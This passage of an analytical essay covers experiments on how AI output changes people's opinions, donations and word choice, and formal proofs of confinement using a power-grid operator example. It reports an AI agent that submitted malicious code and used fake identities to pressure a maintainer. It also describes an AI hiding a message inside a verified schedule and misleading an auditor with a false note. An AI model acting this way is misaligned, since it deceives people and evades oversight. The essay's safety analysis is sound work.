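Nobody has measured η, δ, α or c for a real assistant, so the threshold of 15 rounds is an illustration, not a recommendation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Liao and Bhatt, 2025) argues that measuring overreliance should become central to research on language models and to their deployment. Some experiments record how often people follow advice. In one, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people who consulted a chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong answers. Such a rate describes people at one moment, but estimating η would mean following the same users over many sessions and comparing how their reliance changes after different kinds of messages.

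## Experiments on what people do after reading AI output

Oberman's parameters describe people, so researchers can't get them by inspecting a program and must instead show people messages and record what they do. Security researchers already had a method to test for an information flow in a system whose internals they can't inspect, and it also works when the system contains a person.

### Testing for a flow from outside

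Investigators looking for an official who is leaking documents sometimes give each suspect a slightly different version of a document and see which one a newspaper prints. Tschantz and colleagues treat this technique, called a barium meal, as an information-flow analysis in which the system is a person. The investigators can't watch what the suspects do, but they control what each suspect receives.

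Tschantz and colleagues' website experiments add random assignment. To find out whether Google uses visitors' behaviour to choose advertisements, an experimenter runs many fresh browsers, each standing in for one visitor, and randomly picks some to visit, say, car websites first. All the browsers then load the same page, and the experimenter collects the advertisements. If the two groups' advertisements differ by more than chance could plausibly explain, the visits affected them.

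A permutation test works out how much luck could explain. Write y for the list of results, with the treated units first, and choose a statistic s that grows as the groups differ, such as the mean of the first group minus the mean of the second. The test shuffles the list in every possible way and calculates

p = (number of orderings π with s(π(y)) ≥ s(y)) / (number of orderings).

If the treatment does nothing, the actual ordering is one of many equally likely ones. A small p therefore means either something improbable happened or the treatment had an effect.

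Suppose we send "buy" to four shopkeepers chosen by lottery and "hold" to four others. Three of the "buy" group order stock, and none of the "hold" group do. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, and 5 of them put all three orders in the "buy" group, so p is 5/70, or 0.07. Scientists usually want p below 0.05 or 0.01. With 50 shopkeepers in each group and a reliance of 0.3, we expect about 22 orders after "buy" and 7 after "hold", which gives a p of about 0.0009.

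Noninterference amounts to the absence of a causal effect, so a randomised trial of AI messages tests for it when information passes through people. Tschantz and colleagues point out that a representative sample is needed to show that an effect is widespread, but not to show that it exists.

The units may also affect one another. In one run of an experiment, browsers working alone received 37 different advertisements, while browsers working alongside seven others received 25. A permutation test can still show that an effect exists even then. But if shopkeepers talk to one another, the "hold" group may hear about the other message, and the measured difference will understate the message's effect.

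Indirect effects are much harder to detect. In the earlier example, each shopkeeper copied the one before with probability 0.3. The table gives roughly how many such chains each group would need for an 80% chance of finding the effect at p < 0.05.

| Person tested | Gap between the groups | Chains needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper who reads the message | 0.30 | 25 |
| Her neighbour | 0.09 | 265 |
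| The neighbour's copier | 0.027 | 2,800 |
| The tenth person | 0.000006 | 57 billion |

A trial on individuals could not detect the effect on the tenth person, even if many such effects added up to a large total. An experimenter could instead treat a whole town as one unit, send the message to randomly chosen towns, and count every order in each town. Similarly, Tschantz and colleagues studied Google and its advertisers as a single system.

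### Arguing with an AI for fourteen minutes

The most demanding recent trials compare AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supported the work and employs several of the researchers.

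In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned them at random to a text conversation with an AI arguing for the proposal, with a human arguing for it, or with a chatbot discussing a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. After the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, participants rated the proposal again.

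Hackenburg and colleagues mainly wanted to compare AI with people. For confinement, the useful comparison is between the AI that argued and the chatbot that didn't, because only the AI's output differs between those two conditions.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
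| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics. Researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered bonuses of up to £1,000. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

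Part of the AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). So a limit on output can reduce influence, at least on average. Here it reduced the AI's effect by about 4 points, to nearly 10.

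These readers were poor at rejecting false claims, which a policy might rely on them to do. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones.

### What people gave, and what lasted

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to donate to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. On average, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had a neutral chat, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

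In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. People in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

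These follow-up results, which the researchers had not planned in advance, are the best evidence against the idea that a single conversation changes people for good. But the charity kept the first donations, which came to about £325 more than the 1,528 people in the AI group would have given after a neutral chat. Under a policy that protects the charity's bank balance from the AI's messages, that increase would be a lasting violation, even if every donor later lost interest in the cause.

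Hackenburg and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Their participants had volunteered for paid online surveys, the persuaders were strangers, and £1 is a small stake. Outside a study, few people will spend 14 minutes in a text conversation with somebody who is trying to change their mind. Earlier AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people, and the new results cover only text. How often people encounter an AI's arguments may also matter more than how persuasive each one is. These caveats do not cast doubt on the finding that the messages affected the people who read them.

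### Suggestions that people refuse

Users of a writing assistant may mistake its ideas for their own, whereas participants in a debate can at least tell that their partner is arguing for something.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant shifted the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' own answers in a survey. The survey came straight after the writing, so it doesn't show whether the change in their views lasted.

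Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, with over 2,500 people in total. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. When one typed "In my view," the assistant completed the sentence with an argument that it should be. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a 1-to-5 scale than people who wrote without them. That is nearly an eighth of the scale, similar to the shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable. A warning that the AI could make mistakes did little to reduce the effect, and about three quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

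The shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that they were about 30% of participants. It also reports that the same arguments changed people's views less when shown as a plain list than when offered as suggestions during writing. A system that tracks an AI's influence by labelling its text would mark each accepted sentence as untrusted. It would treat an essay with no accepted sentences as entirely the writer's own, which would have been wrong in this experiment. A sound policy would have to label the essay of anyone who had seen a suggestion.

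*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, finding that people using AI assistants shift from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on the ideas the AI presents. Someone can reject the AI's wording and still spend the session thinking about the points it raised. Naaman told Science News that he asks an AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. Like the payment note in Theo's case, his notes record what he wanted before the AI could influence it.

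When people answer a question before seeing an AI's answer, researchers can also measure how often they change their minds. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of the trials in which the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed. The 32.7% is a rough estimate of reliance, ε, for this task, and is coincidentally close to the shopkeeper's 0.3. But people may rely on an AI much more when a question is harder than judging faces, or much less when they care more about the answer.

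### Words that spread into speech

All of these experiments studied only the person who used the AI. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for ChatGPT's influence in conversations between people. They asked GPT models to edit human-written texts and noted which words became more common. "Delve", "showcase" and "meticulous" were among the words that increased most. They then searched 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts for the same words.

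ChatGPT reached the public all at once, so there was no untreated group to compare with. For each word, Yakura and colleagues built a comparison from other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that their combined use followed that word's use before the release in November 2022. If the two diverge afterwards, ChatGPT is the likely cause. To see how large a divergence chance could produce, they applied the same method to the comparison words, much as in a permutation test.

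Thirteen to 18 months after the release, science and technology podcasters were using "delve" about 44% more than the substitute predicted. The rise was 32% in education podcasts, which was borderline statistically significant, and 31% in business podcasts. A sample of all kinds of podcasts showed a weak rise of 9%, and sports podcasts showed a fall of 7%.

Use of "delve" then dropped below the predicted level, by 15% in science and technology and by 35% in the general sample. The drop began around the time OpenAI replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT and people were starting to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their predicted levels. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people avoid a word once it marks them as an AI user.

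If so, both the rise and the fall violate noninterference, because ChatGPT still affects the word choice of podcasters who avoid a word because of it. If ChatGPT first increased and then decreased the use of a word, an average over the whole period could show no change.

In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of the descriptions and its synonym in 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

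Neither study measured whether the word passes from a first reader to somebody who never used the AI. The podcast data don't show which speakers had used ChatGPT and which had picked up "delve" from a colleague. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network of speakers who copy their neighbours, and a single well-connected source reached people who had no direct contact with it, but this result follows from how they set up the network. In a direct trial, participants would describe the pictures to a real partner, and researchers would record the partner's words. Yakura and colleagues say that the chatbot affected word choice about as much as people affect each other's word choice in conversation. If partners copied participants at the same rate, the 36-point effect they estimated would shrink to about 13 points in the partner, and fewer than 200 pairs in each group would probably be enough to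 detect it.

### A maintainer who said no

Readers can also stop a flow. In July 2026 AISI tested AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to press the project's reviewer, known as a maintainer, to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

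The messages didn't affect the contents of the software, which was the outcome that mattered most. But the maintainer had to deal with them, so noninterference from the messages to the maintainer's working day fails. A designer who cares only about the software can accept this failure.

The maintainer could also inspect the code itself, whatever the fake identities said about it. Most people who read an AI's advice lack that advantage. Someone choosing between two plausible business plans, for example, has nothing comparable to examine.

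One refusal is weak evidence about the next attempt. If each attempt of this kind succeeds with some fixed probability, a single failure rules out only probabilities above 95%, at the usual 5% level. Ruling out probabilities of 5% or more would take 59 refusals in a row under the same conditions, and the volunteers who approved AI agents' harmful requests did so far more than 5% of the time. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It also warns that it saw few events, under unusual conditions, and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

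### Averages and the worst message

Let m₀ be a neutral message. A trial picks another message m and an outcome Y and estimates the gap

g(m, Y) = | average of Y after m − average of Y after m₀ |.

To claim approximate confinement, a designer must show that the largest gap, over every message the AI could send and every outcome the policy protects, is below some limit δ. Each trial estimates one of these gaps, and the largest gap is at least that big. Experiments can therefore refute such a claim, as the donation results do for any δ below about 20 pence, but they cannot prove it, however many are run.

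The largest gap measured so far also tends to grow when researchers look more closely. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI the strategy that had worked best in earlier research on opinions, supplying a lot of information. They changed the instructions for the donation experiment because earlier work had found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act. The message with the largest effect on what people say may thus have a modest effect on what they do, and a safe result for one outcome gives little assurance about another.

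Averaging over people can also hide an effect. If a message raises support for a policy by 10 points among half of its readers and lowers it by 10 points among the other half, the average doesn't change, although the message changed every reader's support. The permutation test can handle this case because it allows any statistic. An experimenter who compared the spread of the ratings instead of their averages would have a good chance of seeing the effect, but would have to think of doing so.

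If testers draw 3,000 messages at random from those an AI sends and find none harmful, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in a thousand are harmful. An AI that sends a million messages a day could still send up to a thousand harmful ones. Testers can't tell how a message influences people just by reading it, so each of the 3,000 would need its own trial, with enough people to detect whatever size of effect the policy forbids. The limit holds only as long as the AI keeps choosing its messages in the same way, so it no longer applies once the developer updates the model or somebody gives it a new goal.

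## Proofs of safety against a world model that includes people

Trials can't show that untested messages are safe, so a designer who wants assurance about them needs a proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposes a guarantee, with a stated probability, that covers every plausible situation in which people might deploy an AI system.

David Dalrymple wrote this as director of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme builds on guaranteed safe AI, an approach that he, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed in 2024. It has three components:

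- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

When a person reads the AI's output, whatever they do in response is one of the AI's effects on the outside world. A complete world model would therefore have to include readers.

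Certificates in Dalrymple's plan typically establish that if condition A holds at one time, the probability of B at a later time lies within a certain range. One of his example specifications limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This resembles noninterference because it compares a world in which the AI acts with one in which it doesn't, but it restricts only harm and allows a small probability of it.

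An untrusted AI can do the difficult work of finding an answer. A certifying algorithm supplies evidence along with its answer, and a program simple enough for people to verify by hand can check that evidence, so users don't have to trust the system that found the answer.

### People in ARIA's programme

Under Dalrymple's 2024 plan, advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification. They would also search for proofs and train a controller, the program that makes the decisions, to be easy to verify. Dalrymple called the resulting safeguard a gatekeeper and suggested it could be used to balance electricity grids, manage supply chains and design clinical trials. World models for these uses mostly represent people in large numbers, as when a lockdown changes the demand for electricity.

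Nora Ammann was the programme's new director by the time it published a new thesis in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists total funding of £59 million.

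Ammann distinguishes certified decision support from closed-loop systems. In decision support, a planning tool makes recommendations with guarantees relative to a formal model, and people decide what to do with them. In a closed loop, software acts on its own. The new thesis doesn't explain how a proof should represent the people who receive recommendations, or which outputs they may see.

Both theses call for a modelling language that can express Bayesian uncertainty, where the model assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where it lists them without probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, a proof has to hold for every possibility listed. A designer could model a reader either way, or keep the AI's text away from readers.

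### One evening's power schedule

Suppose a city needs between 140 and 160 megawatts this evening, and demand exceeds 160 on one such evening in 100,000. A local power plant supplies some of the electricity, and the rest arrives over a single line that can safely carry 100 megawatts.

An AI chooses the output s of the local plant. The line then carries at most 160 − s, so the schedule is safe if s is at least 60. Electricity from the line is cheaper, so the cheapest safe schedule sets s to exactly 60. The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per evening that the AI causes an overload.

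Petra, the engineer on duty, can set the plant to anything from 0 to 100. The AI could send her only the number, 60, or it could add an explanation: "Wind will keep the line cool tonight, and its temperature alarm has been unreliable this week." If the claim about the alarm is false, Petra may ignore a real alarm. A checker can approve the number with one subtraction, but that doesn't test the explanation.

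### If Petra may do anything

The most cautious proof treats Petra's response with Knightian uncertainty, as an unknown function f from messages to actions. The proof has to hold for every f under which she acts safely when the AI is silent. Under one such f, she sets the plant to 0 whenever a message arrives, and the line then carries at least 140 megawatts and overloads.

The proof can therefore succeed only if

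P(overload | a) ≤ 1/10,000 for every action a that Petra can take.

This condition doesn't depend on the message. It blocks every message, including the bare number, if Petra has even one dangerous option, and allows every message, however misleading, if she has none.

An interlock, a device that blocks the dangerous settings below 60, would limit Petra to settings between 60 and 100, and the line would carry between 40 and 100 megawatts. The proof would then hold with or without the explanation. Dana's mandate protected her from her AI agent in the same way, by limiting what she could approve.

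But Petra has a key that disables the interlock, because a fire might force her to shut the plant down. She can also phone a neighbouring control room, and next month she will advise the company on whether to replace the line. If the world model includes any such action that could cause an overload, the proof fails for every message. If the designer leaves these actions out, the proof holds only for a world in which Petra can't take them.

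This approach needs no theory of how people respond to text. That could be useful because, as Dalrymple notes, some sets of possibilities don't come with a measure of probability, and a modeller has no obvious way to assign one. The possible responses to any text an AI might write are a plausible example.

### If Petra behaves as the records suggest

A designer could instead give Petra's responses probabilities, estimated from control-room records. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If the model misjudges the probability of any event by at most η, then

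P(overload in reality) ≤ P(overload in the model) + η.

Suppose the model gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of an overload, and its description of Petra could be wrong by one percentage point. The guaranteed upper bound on the risk is then about 1 in 100, a hundred times the permitted risk. Better measurements of the line and the plant would hardly lower this bound, because nearly all the uncertainty is about Petra.

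Reducing that uncertainty would take a lot of data. By the same arithmetic as for randomly drawn messages, the company would need about 30,000 evenings without a dangerous mistake to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. One control room would take 82 years to collect that many evenings, and 82 control rooms would take one year.

The modelling languages in both ARIA theses would allow a compromise in which the model gives a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Suppose Petra follows the AI's recommendation with some probability between 0 and 0.4, perhaps because the company has capped her reliance, and otherwise sets the plant to 60. The proof must then hold for every probability in that range.

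Now suppose the AI recommends a setting of 55, which overloads the line if demand exceeds 155, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. The risk could be as high as 0.4 × 1/1,000, or 4 in 10,000, so the recommendation fails. A recommendation of 60 passes even if Petra always follows it. With this proof, unlike the fully cautious one, we can distinguish a good recommendation from a bad one.

It doesn't cover the claim about the alarm, because that claim doesn't recommend anything. Petra would draw her own conclusion from it, just as the user of the sycophantic chatbot did from selected facts. A model that covered the claim would have to predict what she infers from each sentence the AI might write.

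The period a proof covers also matters. Dalrymple asked for guarantees over a finite horizon, and a certificate for this evening's schedule expires at midnight. The explanation Petra read may still make her distrust the alarm next month. By then the AI is recommending nothing unusual, and the new certificate relies on a model of Petra in which she never read the explanation.

Both theses propose checking, while the system runs, whether events are consistent with the world model. If Petra disabled the interlock every week, a monitor would soon show that the model had described her wrongly. If the modeled rate of a mistake is once in 10,000 evenings, the first warning could be the overload itself.

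### If Petra sees only what a program has checked

The designer could also stop the AI from sending Petra any text. The AI would send its schedule in a fixed format to a checker, which would pass it to the plant's equipment. Petra would see only the verdict, "verified" or "not verified". If the check failed, a backup program would set the plant to 100 megawatts, leaving the line with 40 to 60. This follows Ammann's description of a closed-loop system, in which a certificate covers the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

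Restricting the output to "yes" or "no" is an older idea. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, list it among proposed controls for AI systems that only answer questions. They recommend working on narrower systems that do mathematics and on connecting software that computes answers with software that checks proofs. They warn that a more general AI could exploit flaws in a narrow system to give its users answers that are hard to verify. A proof checker is useful only if the human reader doesn't also receive answers that bypass it.

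The restriction also limits which of the AI's abilities a company can use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research on turning part of what an AI has learned into formally verified code. It compares the AI to a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises her mother the way she does. A power schedule is like the rocket program, because someone can state exactly what makes it correct. The system would probably have to exclude an AI's hunch that the line is ageing badly, even if the hunch was right.

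A verified schedule could still carry a message. If the AI may choose any whole number from 60 to 100 for each hour of the day, it has 41 choices per hour, or about 129 bits a day. That is enough for a short note, which anybody who can see the plant's output could read. The designer could prevent this by accepting only the cheapest safe schedule, together with evidence that no cheaper one exists and a fixed rule for breaking ties. The grid data would then determine the schedule, and the AI could only supply it or fail to. Lampson's masking did the same for a bill, but the customer had to work out the right amount, whereas the operator here only has to check the schedule.

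Without an explanation, Petra may miss an error in the world model. Suppose a repair crew has temporarily lowered the line's limit to 80 megawatts and nobody has updated the model. The schedule of 60 still passes the check, but the line may now overload. Petra knows about the crew, but if she sees only the word "verified", she has no reason to mention it.

A program could write the explanation from the data the checker uses, so that the AI chooses none of the words: "Plant set to 60 because demand may reach 160 and the line's limit is 100." Petra would see the outdated limit and could correct it. But she wouldn't learn about anything the AI noticed that the world model doesn't represent, such as an unusual pattern in the line's temperature.

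| How the proof treats Petra | Schedule only | Schedule with the AI's explanation | What the guarantee rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| She may do anything in her power | Passes if she has no dangerous option | Passes if she has no dangerous option | A complete list of her options |
| She follows estimated probabilities | Passes if the estimates are accurate enough | Also needs estimates for every text the AI might write | Data about engineers |
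| She sees only checked output | Passes | Not allowed; a program writes the explanation | The model of the grid, and the absence of other routes to Petra |

### Other people who see the schedule

Petra may not be the only reader. A company that publishes its schedule also tells a saboteur when the line will be full. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker, in which an AI gives advice that both can read.

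They prove that three conditions cannot all hold across a broad class of such games:

- the advice always gives the defender enough information to work out her best strategy;
- in at least one game, the advice doesn't give the attacker enough to work out his;
- both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof works because an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can find his own by solving a set of linear equations, though finding it from scratch can be hard. The theorem assumes that he can solve such equations and is at least as capable as the defender. It concerns optimal strategies in a game played once, so it doesn't establish how much harm partial advice would do.

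In a simpler example from Mattsson and colleagues, treasure lies in one of two places, and a defender and an attacker each search one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both search the same place, each gets ½. With no advice, each gets ½ on average. If only the defender knows where the treasure is, she gets ¾ on average, because the attacker guesses wrong half the time. If the AI tells both, each gets ½ again, so the public advice does not help her.

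This supports sending the schedule only to the control room, and Mattsson and colleagues point out that AI companies already give only approved users early access to some models. But private advice can affect people who never read it. In another of their games, the defender can guess which of two situations she is in or decline to guess, and she loses 10 if she guesses wrong.

Without the AI, she declines. The attacker chooses his best response to that, and she gets 3. With an AI that privately tells her the truth, she guesses correctly, but the attacker knows she has this help. He switches to a different move, and she gets only 2.

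A saboteur who knows that the grid company uses an AI to run its line near the limit might change his plans without ever seeing a schedule. A world model that assumes everyone else behaves as they would have without the AI would miss this. The specification that compares the AI with doing nothing therefore needs a prediction of how other people respond to the AI's existence as well as to its messages.

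### Scientist AI and forecasts that defeat themselves

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals. As Mattsson and colleagues describe it, one part generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions by inference from those theories. The first part is a world model, like the one in guaranteed safe AI. A company might therefore ask such a system how likely a schedule is to cause harm.

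Mattsson and colleagues doubt that anyone could build an oracle with the properties their theorems assume. If one group can build an isolated oracle, other groups can presumably build more, and an AI that capable might act directly or try to change its confinement. They also point out that an oracle's advice can change the outcome it is meant to inform. Advice that lets a defender sabotage the attacker could reverse their roles, and the AI would then have to decide whom to favour. They raise these problems in their discussion but do not prove them as theorems.

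Suppose a second plant stands in reserve, and the chance of an overload is 2% with the reserve off and 0.1% with it running. Petra starts the reserve whenever the AI forecasts a chance of 1% or more. Any such forecast leads to a chance of 0.1%, and any lower forecast leads to 2%, so no single figure is correct once she has read it. In the earlier bank example, some forecast of withdrawals could come true because depositors responded gradually.

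An AI with no interest in the outcome would face the same problem, since it comes from Petra's rule for using the forecast. She can avoid it by asking for a separate forecast for each action. "The chance is 2% if the reserve stays off and 0.1% if it runs" remains true whatever she does next, because each figure assumes a particular action. The answer is still meant to influence her. It covers only the actions she asked about, so a world model would still need to account for anything else she might do after reading it.

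### Objections and replies

Dalrymple organised the 2024 thesis around three objections he hoped to disprove: that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world, that training AI systems to satisfy such a specification wouldn't be economically competitive, and that hardly anyone would use such systems if they existed.

Dalrymple replied to the objection about specification by saying that researchers shouldn't try to write down a fixed description of the world. He cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that the world's complexity is endless and that people should build methods for discovering it. Dalrymple therefore wanted tools that would let experts in a field develop and correct their own models with AI assistance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* agrees that verifiable world models could allow precise reasoning about an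 AI's effects, but says that they "remain challenging to construct".

Dalrymple's criteria for early applications count against modelling individual readers. He looked for subjects with a solid scientific consensus, adequate measurements, and outcomes that don't depend too sensitively on starting conditions. He also wanted the main difficulty to be the number of components. Although people cause electricity demand, it meets these criteria fairly well because operators measure it constantly and the habits of many households average out.

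Petra's response to a paragraph doesn't meet those conditions. No accepted theory predicts it, nobody can observe what she would have done after reading a different paragraph, and a single word may change her response. The AI also chooses the paragraph and could choose it to mislead her, a problem that a demand forecaster doesn't face with the weather. Dalrymple also warned that even a fully transparent model of crime or social outcomes can contain hidden bias in its structure and parameter values. A model of how engineers respond to advice would carry a similar risk.

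A defender of world models can reply that a proof doesn't need an accurate prediction of Petra, only limits on her behaviour that are wide enough to be true. The designer can widen the range of probabilities where the evidence is weak, and rely on a monitor and a backup if events fall outside it. This works if the range stays narrow enough to be useful. If the designer widens it to include any response, the proof again allows Petra to do anything, so either every message passes or none does.

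Dalrymple hoped to answer the economic objections by showing that provably safe AI could arrive in under 15 years and earn more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. He thought this would make it rational for competitors to cooperate. Ammann's thesis no longer relies on competitors agreeing to do so.

Ammann's evidence that verification can work comes from software. She cites a US military research programme in which verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. The result is impressive, but the seL4 proof concerns how a program behaves and doesn't require a model of what people believe after reading its output.

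People also read AI output while the proof is being prepared. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over more of the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. Under both theses, AI helps write them. Dalrymple's plan also included AI systems that discuss parts of the model with people.

Suppose an AI drafts the model of Petra's grid with the line's limit set at 100, and adds a note saying that repair crews never lower it. If the note is false and the auditor believes it, the checker will approve schedules that overload the line during repairs, and every certificate will be valid relative to the model. Ammann wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The tools would protect the auditor best if a program that the AI can't influence chose what they show. The auditor could also compare the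 limit with the company's repair records, as Theo compared a payment with his own note. The certificates can't replace this check, because each one assumes that the audited model is correct.
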